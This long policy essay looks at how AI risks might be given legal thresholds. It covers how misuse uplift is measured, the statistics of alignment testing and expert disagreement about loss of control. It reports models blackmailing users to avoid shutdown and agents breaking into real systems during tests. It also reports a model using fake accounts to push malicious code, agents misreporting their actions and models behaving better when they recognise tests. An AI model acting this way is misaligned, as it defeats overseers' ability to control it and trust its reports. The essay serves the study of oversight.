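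Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in April 2026, when it wrote that its lower threshold was hard to apply with confidence. It also wrote that, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help", which was not what the company had meant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

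Companies often act before they know whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level, the first model to be put there.

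A duty that begins when a developer can't rule out a capability is much easier to apply than one that requires proof that the capability exists, and it gives the developer a reason to run better tests. This explains how these thresholds have had real effects even though uplift is hard to measure. The weakness is that each company decides for itself what it can rule out.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check and that would apply to every company. Their candidate for cyberattacks was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model passes only if it completes every step, and testers can repeat the exercise without recruiting anyone. No model released before 2026 had completed it.

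Two models released in April 2026 completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 tries, and OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and started a program that gave vetted users wider access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 tries, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require a response, though Anthropic could still take precautions. The gap between the two scores is uncertain because each model had only ten tries. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview.

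The proposed minimum would require extra safeguards once a model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of tries and the computing budget in advance, because models get further with more computing power. Both models would have met this minimum.

The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky try. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of meeting it in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. Regulators could fix this by setting a minimum success rate and running enough tries to measure it, though they would have to defend the rate they chose.

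The test measures capability rather than uplift, since it has no comparison group and no human attacker. A separate model of global cybercrime links capability to harm. It starts with an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided the total among ten kinds of attack. They then assumed that AI would add 2% to 20% to the number of attempts of each kind, and assumed a success rate for the added attempts. On these assumptions, the extra harm would be $67.9 billion a year if the public could use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview.

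Anterola and colleagues describe their parameters as illustrative, and their results show why the dollar figure should not be put in a law. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still account for about $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore cover models that fail the network test completely. That limit would also have little to do with the $1 billion figure in the state laws, which refers to one incident, because most of the estimated harm consists of small losses.

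The calculation also omits some of the harm in the general formula, because it counts only the added attempts. In the invented example, the same method would give 60 extra deaths (2 × 0.03 × 1,000) instead of 260, since it ignores the improved odds of the ten original attackers. It also assumes that AI does nothing to help defenders, which pushes the estimate up. Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed minimum by the change from no completions to some, which is a sounder basis than these figures.

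For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical minimum. Analysts can correct their estimates of cybercrime against records of breaches and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that every term in the formula is a guess, and experts who estimate the chance of success at each stage have no outcomes to compare with their estimates. The available tests don't make up for this lack of data. Models now score about 52% on a widely used test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of an attack. Anthropic's trials cover more of it, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

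Anterola and colleagues specify a future threshold for biology. It would apply when a model multiplied the estimated chance of a successful attack by a set factor, such as two, and the gain came at the difficult physical stages. Nobody has yet produced the estimates it needs. Misuse is therefore less legible than the usual explanation suggests, at least for the danger that policymakers mention most. The companies state clearly who might do what with biological weapons, but they leave the amount of extra danger to judgment.

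Even the cyber minimum would need a law to make it enforceable. California can penalize a developer for violating its own safety framework, but not for falling short of a shared industry standard.

### Which baseline should a law fix?

The same model can show large uplift or none, depending on what the comparison group can use. OpenAI's biological threshold measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold measures it against a world without generative AI. Gupta and colleagues define uplift relative to publicly available tools, but the comparison group in their trial had only a search engine.

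Measuring a baseline without AI is becoming harder. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on both the participants' laptops and the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their comparison group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results. People who have used AI for years also bring what they have learned from it to a trial.

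One alternative is to compare a new model with an existing one. If the new model provides no uplift, it may be harmless, or both models may be dangerous. Small increases can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a law applies when a model doubles the chance of success compared with the best model already available, and three successive models each multiply that chance by 1.8. None reaches the threshold, but together they make success almost six times as likely.

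A moving baseline also lets the least careful company lower the standard for others. Once one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the next can argue that its own model adds no new danger. That argument has some force, because if anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the new one will prevent little harm and still inconvenience its legitimate users. Existing models should therefore influence how strict the safeguards are, but they should not remove a developer's duty entirely, since every developer could then excuse itself by pointing to the others.

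A law should therefore use a fixed baseline without generative AI to decide when a duty begins, and should list the tools the comparison group may use. Specifying the baseline by date alone would not be enough, because testers cannot recreate the internet of 2021. They could instead keep the results of a well-run comparison group and reuse them for later models, provided the tasks and the kind of participant stay the same. Developers could separately report how a new model compares with current AI models, so that regulators can see both how much the new model adds and how much AI as a whole has changed the risk.

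## Why is there no agreed measure of misalignment?

Uplift trials and simulated attacks measure what someone can achieve by trying. Misalignment is a disposition, so a test for it has to show what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A driving test can show whether a candidate is able to reverse into a parking space, but not whether they speed when late for work, because almost nobody speeds with an examiner in the car.

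### Capability and disposition

One genuine success in a capability test proves that a model has the capability, so testers can coach the model, give it more computing power and let it try again. Mythos Preview failed four of its ten tries at the simulated network attack, but the other six showed that it could complete one. Coaching ruins a test of disposition, because a model that deceives people on a tester's instructions has shown only that it can deceive them.

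Good behavior cannot prove that a model is aligned, since a model that has behaved well a thousand times may still misbehave the next time. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. But testers can work up from easier tasks, and a model that cannot scan a network is unlikely to be able to take one over. Honesty can't be tested in stages like this, because a model that never lies about small matters might still lie to avoid being shut down.

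If a model deceives a tester even once without being prompted to, it is disposed to deceive at least sometimes. A law could impose a duty as soon as that happens, but it would probably cover every frontier model. In simulations published in 2025, models from across the AI industry sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures in simulations, where agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence later results and coached whistleblowers. To separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, a threshold would have to limit how often and how badly a model may misbehave.

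### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 such trials, the bound is about 3%. To get it below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

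A limit of one failure per million tasks may not be strict enough. A service that completes ten million tasks a day would still have ten failures a day. That might be tolerable if a failure means that an agent falsely claims to have checked some code, but not if it means that the agent copies itself to an outside server. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Such a chart helps compare how serious incidents are, but it can't give a rate because it leaves out the tasks on which nothing went wrong.

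AI companies can collect millions of records of their models' activity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic ran the search after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of fewer than one incident per 100 million transcripts.

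The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a very different figure when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%).

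Both figures can be correct. About 98% of the transcripts in Anthropic's search showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to break into outside systems. In AISI's exercise, it had that chance every time. A failure rate therefore means little until someone decides which situations to count, and the three million trials would have to resemble how people will use the model.

The reviewer also has to notice the failures. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it missed a set of transcripts with internet access. If reviewers catch half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, but they seldom know what share they catch.

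### Tests that do not resemble use

Testers usually invent a scenario, which can make the result hard to interpret. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company it believes is fictional may only be doing the exercise. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back.

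Models can also recognize a test and behave better because of it. In the main version of the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. When the researchers told it to consider first whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the user in 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said the scenario was a test. The gap is large, but it is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behavior.

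Clean trials are weaker evidence of a low failure rate when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes. After 1,000 clean trials, the formula gives a failure rate below 0.3%. But only about ten of those trials showed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Running more tests of the same kind lowers that upper bound slowly, and testers who don't know how many tests the model has recognized can't correct the estimate.

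This problem has already divided Anthropic and AISI, which have access to much the same evidence. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were better at recognizing tests. A regulator would need to know which it was, because better test recognition makes a model look safer without making it safer.

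Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. A legal threshold would probably make this worse. If a company could not release a model until it scored below some rate of deception, its engineers would have a strong reason to keep training until it did, and the score would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Uplift tests have less of this problem, because training a model to fail them usually makes it less helpful to an attacker too, unless the model is failing deliberately.

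Behavior also changes with context. In the blackmail experiment, adding one instruction changed the results. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes "pervasive" from "context-dependent" misalignment and acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company also warns that dispositions might change suddenly as models get larger. A clean record for one model under one set of instructions may therefore be weak evidence of how its successor will behave, or even of how the same model will behave after a customer rewrites its instructions.

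### Whose intentions count?

Even with a perfect record of a model's behavior, people could disagree about which parts of that behavior were misaligned. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of loss of control from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to misalignment with "human intent or values". But intent and values can conflict, and so can the intentions of different people, as when a user tells a system to escape its developer. An agent that coaches a whistleblower may be acting against the company that deployed it while doing what many citizens would want.

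A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a similar problem. Its definition of loss of control includes a system that pursues goals different from those intended by its "human designers or operators". If the designer forbids something the operator orders, the system arguably meets the definition whether it obeys the operator or refuses.

A tester can measure misalignment by counting how often a model breaks one chosen set of rules, such as those its developer publishes. But using developers' own rules produces a different scale for each company. A developer with strict rules would record more violations than one with loose rules, even if their models behaved identically, and either could improve its score by relaxing its rules. If a legislature wrote the rules itself, it would have to decide in advance how a general-purpose assistant should behave when its developer, its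 user and the public want different things.

Difficulties like these have led some researchers to avoid relying on dispositions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, set aside both capabilities and dispositions because current understanding is limited. Their plan for preparing governments for loss of control focuses instead on where people deploy a system, what resources it can access and what it has permission to do.

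### How METR judged the risk without a metric

Some people have to judge misalignment without an agreed measure. Anthropic began publishing assessments in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented their assessment as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might impose later. They wrote that the policy had until then come into force mainly for misuse.

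In its August 2026 report, which covers models up to July 15, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. Both ratings are verbal labels, and no measured quantity separates them.

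The report supports its rating with a series of claims, much like a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train models badly, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

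Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument alone would divide the odds by four. If the arguments are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If all four depend on the same evidence, the odds are divided only once, and the probability is 20%. The model's ability to recognize tests could be a shared weakness, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests.

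METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company withheld from the public version.

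The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a regulator could hardly base a legal duty on a review that the regulated company had the right to suppress.

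An earlier review relied on similar evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because the model might have recognized that it was being tested, and it pointed to minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR added that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

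Limited capabilities and a clean public record are good reasons to think that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but neither would work as a measure of its disposition. A public record exists only after release, so it can't be used in a test required before release, and limited capabilities stop being reassuring as models improve. METR could agree that the risk was low without knowing how well aligned the models were.

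METR could be more specific when Anthropic had set a threshold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Applying that threshold also took judgment, but the disagreement was about whether models had reached a stated level, and there was no stated level for misalignment. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says that companies' claims about loss of control are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus for now on producing and publishing evidence.

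### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has acted on alignment tests without an agreed measure of misalignment. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

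OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor instead of using an absolute scale, so it only had to decide whether the new model deceived people more than the old one, not how much deception is too much in general. It had also already introduced an alignment evaluation, for GPT-6 Astra, that could block a model before OpenAI's own staff began to use it.

The consequence was more severe than that of a capability finding earlier that month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The model that did badly on alignment tests was withheld. This counts against any strong version of the claim that nobody can act on evidence about dispositions.

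It is weaker evidence that a law could do the same. OpenAI set the bar itself, and if it had released the model, nobody outside the company could have shown that it had broken a rule. It also had commercial reasons to hold back, because customers will notice an agent that misreports its work or uses their accounts without asking. A model that behaved well in front of customers and testers but badly elsewhere would have passed. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would be hardest on companies whose previous model was unusually good, and it would not cover a company's first model.

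### When the law attaches duties to dispositions

Legislatures and courts have dealt with dangerous tendencies for centuries, mostly without measuring them. The oldest example is the common law on dangerous animals. A dog's owner who knows, or has reason to know, that the dog is unusually dangerous is liable for the harm that results, however careful the owner was. People call this the "one-bite rule", but a previous bite is not required. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), New York's highest court said that growling, snapping or baring teeth could also be evidence of a vicious propensity.

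English law covers dispositions that depend on context. The Animals Act 1971 can make keepers liable for a characteristic that animals of that species normally show only "in particular circumstances", provided the keeper knows of it. In *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses bolted from their field and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held their keepers liable, even though bolting is normal for a panicked horse. A model that misbehaves only under certain instructions has a similar disposition.

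The comparison with AI works well for knowledge, because a developer with a file of incident reports has reason to know of its model's tendencies. An incident involving one copy is also evidence about every other copy, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs. But liability of this kind mostly follows an injury. Some dog laws apply earlier, such as the Dogs Act 1871, which lets English magistrates order an owner to keep a dangerous dog under proper control. Magistrates can rely on what witnesses have seen because a dog doesn't recognize when it is being assessed and change its behavior, as an AI model might. Like the ban on weapons instruction, liability based on knowledge can also discourage monitoring unless the law separately requires tests.

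Professional regulators come closer to imposing a duty that applies before harm occurs. After finding misconduct, a British medical tribunal decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired, which includes judging whether the doctor has corrected the problem and is likely to repeat it. Another tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months during an investigation. In the United States, applicants to become lawyers generally have to prove their own good character. The law specifies who decides these cases and who has to prove them, but the decisions rest on judgment, without anyone calculating a rate of dishonesty.

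A legislature could give a panel the same power over AI models and put the burden of proof on developers. The panel could examine a model far more intrusively than it could a doctor, by running it thousands of times and inspecting its internal workings. But it would lack much of what makes judgments about people tolerable. Tribunals draw on years of conduct under ordinary conditions, and on a shared understanding of why people lie and how to tell whether they are sorry. A new model has no such history, and an apology from it would be poor evidence of reform.

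American courts would probably judge a misaligned model by asking whether its design was defective. Misalignment sounds much like a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from a product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. But that category probably wouldn't apply, because every copy of a model has the same tendencies. In many states, proving a design defect means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An earlier model that was about as useful and deceived people less could be that alternative, so a comparison like the one OpenAI made with GPT-6.1 Astra could become evidence in court. American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026.

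Recall law goes further, because it can impose a duty without proof that anyone has been hurt. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without establishing their cause. The court said that what counts as significant depends on factors such as how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety, and it did not set a fixed number.

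A similar rule for AI would need records of failures in ordinary use and comparable models for comparison, but not a theory of why a model deceives people or a universal scale of deception. Developers could provide these records and comparisons for misreported work and unauthorized actions, which happen often enough to count. But truck wheels break one at a time, so the manufacturer can replace the rest, whereas a developer could not recall a model whose first serious failure was to escape its control.

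## How far do experts disagree about loss of control, and does that block regulation?

Experts can judge how likely AI systems are to escape human control even without a measure of what a model is disposed to do. Their answers range from "implausible" to "likely", and a lawmaker might reasonably hesitate to regulate a danger that some specialists don't believe in. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned to get a common account of the evidence, is the fullest record of this disagreement.

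### Who writes the report, and for whom

World leaders asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version appeared in May 2024. Ninety-six experts then produced the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, and a slightly larger group produced the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appeared between the two editions, including one on safeguards and risk management, Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the second edition, but the writers had the final say over its content, and they do not recommend policies.

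Few governments could produce such a report alone. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate body, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

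### What changed between the two editions

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Expert opinion | Implausible; likely; or modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe | Implausible; or likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |
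| Conditions | Capability, and use of that capability to undermine control | Capability, harmful propensity, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity |
| Current systems | Not capable of undermining human control | Early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not enough for loss of control |

The 2026 definition depends on how hard recovery would be, so it excludes an escape that people could easily reverse. Others use the term more loosely. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, says the state's lawsuit covers 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including the Hugging Face break-in. If the company regained control after an incident, that incident would meet the 2026 definition only if regaining control had been extremely costly.

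Neither edition gives the number of experts who hold each view or the probabilities they assign. Readers cannot tell whether a handful of contributors or half the field considers loss of control implausible. The change from three groups to two may reflect only editing.

The third condition is a more substantial change. Like Apollo Research's plan, it concerns where people deploy a system instead of what the system is disposed to do. A system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for copies of itself, while a customer-service chatbot could not. The 2025 edition mentioned such circumstances only as a factor in how much capability a system would need. The deployment environment is useful to regulators because an inspector can check a system's permissions without knowing its disposition.

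Bengio and colleagues point out that even if governments agreed on thresholds, capabilities might interact in poorly understood ways, which would make it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. For example, to copy itself and keep running, a model would have to obtain computing power, pass a cloud company's identity checks and avoid notice. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models on such tasks in 2025, and the models did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the rest. A separate threshold for each skill could miss a model that failed identity checks but could persuade a person to pass them on its behalf. Experts also don't agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control.

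### What later evidence has overtaken

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and Bengio and colleagues judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. They also wrote that the attempts to undermine control that researchers had seen were rudimentary, took place in laboratories, and usually failed in basic ways or were detected.

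These descriptions are now out of date. Two models completed the 32-step simulated network attack in April 2026. Klonick (2026) recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* how OpenAI's models escaped an internal testing environment before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

The claim that current systems still can't cause a full loss of control is harder to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) repeated it in July. That document came out of a May conference with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. But it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the claim, so it adds no newer evidence. METR provided better support in October, when it judged that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were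 limited, though its judgment covers models only up to mid-July.

Casper and Mindermann call assessing loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They think researchers can make it more concrete by measuring a model's component abilities, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown and improving the software around it. They also describe existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and report fears that such agents could spread online like an invasive species. Their research priorities include defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control, which suggests they don't think adequate ones exist yet.

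The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise concluded in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Casper helped write both editions of the report, and Mindermann was scientific lead of the first.

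### Experts disagree about misuse too

According to Computer Weekly, the 2024 interim report recorded differing opinions on the likelihood of both AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. By 2026, the debate about biological weapons was mainly over how much AI adds to the danger. Some experts think the need for equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill still stops most novices, while others think AI makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. This is hard to settle because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a realistic uplift trial might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers study harmless substitutes.

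Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, so the dispute is about how much difference it makes. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organizations than in the previous year, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI played a secondary part in such trends. Better detection may also explain some of the increases in recorded attacks. Experts don't know whether AI will end up helping attackers or defenders more.

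Experts disagree about both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible. The 2025 edition also gives a milder comparison to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

AI companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 while experts were still arguing about the risk, so disagreement about likelihood can't by itself explain why misuse has clearer thresholds. The difference is that experts on biological weapons mostly disagree about how much AI helps with a familiar series of steps, while experts on loss of control also disagree about what the steps are. Casper and Mindermann write that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years", but they give no comparable estimate for loss of control.

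### Three disagreements in one

An estimate of the chance that a misaligned system escapes control combines three judgments:

chance of loss of control = chance that a capable enough system exists × chance that it is misaligned, if it exists × chance that safeguards fail, if it is misaligned

Suppose one expert puts these at 10%, 90% and 90%, a second at 90%, 10% and 90%, and a third at 90%, 90% and 10%. All three get 8.1%, but they have little reason to support the same law. The first might want the government to track capabilities, the second research into why training goes wrong, and the third a rule requiring companies to maintain the safeguards that work. Someone who answered 90% each time would get 73%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out people who set a system free on purpose.

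The first judgment has changed most. In the 2025 edition, the experts thought the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. Some skeptics argued that AI would never have the necessary capabilities, which is harder to defend after 2026.

The theoretical argument for expecting misalignment is that most goals are easier to reach without an overseer who might interfere. For example, a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Mathematical models support this argument, but some of the main ones falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. They also assume that the system has "goals", which nobody can observe directly.

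The experimental evidence is mixed. Training with human feedback has made models much less likely to produce offensive material. But in one study, raters short of time rewarded a model for summaries that were increasingly convincing and false, some with invented quotations. A model that recognizes tests could also learn to behave well only when it is being tested, much as a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa learns to stay off only when its owner is home.

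Skeptics on the third question expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. Others reply that competition pushes companies to cut back on slow or expensive safeguards, so one that works in principle may not be in place when it is needed.

### The case for AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a leading skeptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also worked on both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor in the writing group.

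They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, and argue that the outside world limits the speed of each. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

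Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, people would have years to find a system's faults in less important jobs before anyone let it run a power grid. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, a concept they find incoherent as people usually define it.

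"AI as Normal Technology" says that society "can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses of AI, and cites the automatic trading halts introduced after the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. For catastrophic risks, it favors resilience and policies that reduce uncertainty. It opposes drastic measures premised on superintelligence being hard to control, and argues that they would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. A sympathetic review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes "normal technology" to mean that society can control AI through "normal order".

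A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and involved an unreleased model. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented it. AI companies have also been quick to adopt AI in one area where mistakes are dangerous. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use it to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

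The break-in doesn't simply refute the skeptics, though. Klonick denies that it shows AI "went rogue", and warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Casper and Mindermann, who take loss of control seriously, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If ordinary safeguards work but companies don't always use them, a skeptic has good reason to support a law requiring them.

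### Other hazards that divided experts

Governments have often regulated hazards while scientists still disagreed about them. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialized countries would halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. An international panel of scientists did not conclude that such chemicals were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole until March 1988. Negotiators could write a precise rule despite the uncertainty because countries could count the tonnes they produced and used.

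Scientific agreement that smoking is harmful did not quickly lead to strict regulation. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress required warning labels the next year. But Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009, after tobacco companies had spent decades disputing the science and lobbying against controls.

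Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a closer parallel to loss of control, because the feared harm had never happened. Biologists disagreed about whether combining DNA from different species would create dangerous organisms. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American research, set levels of laboratory containment for different types of experiment, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Because the type of experiment determined the precautions, the rules could apply without researchers first measuring how dangerous an organism was.

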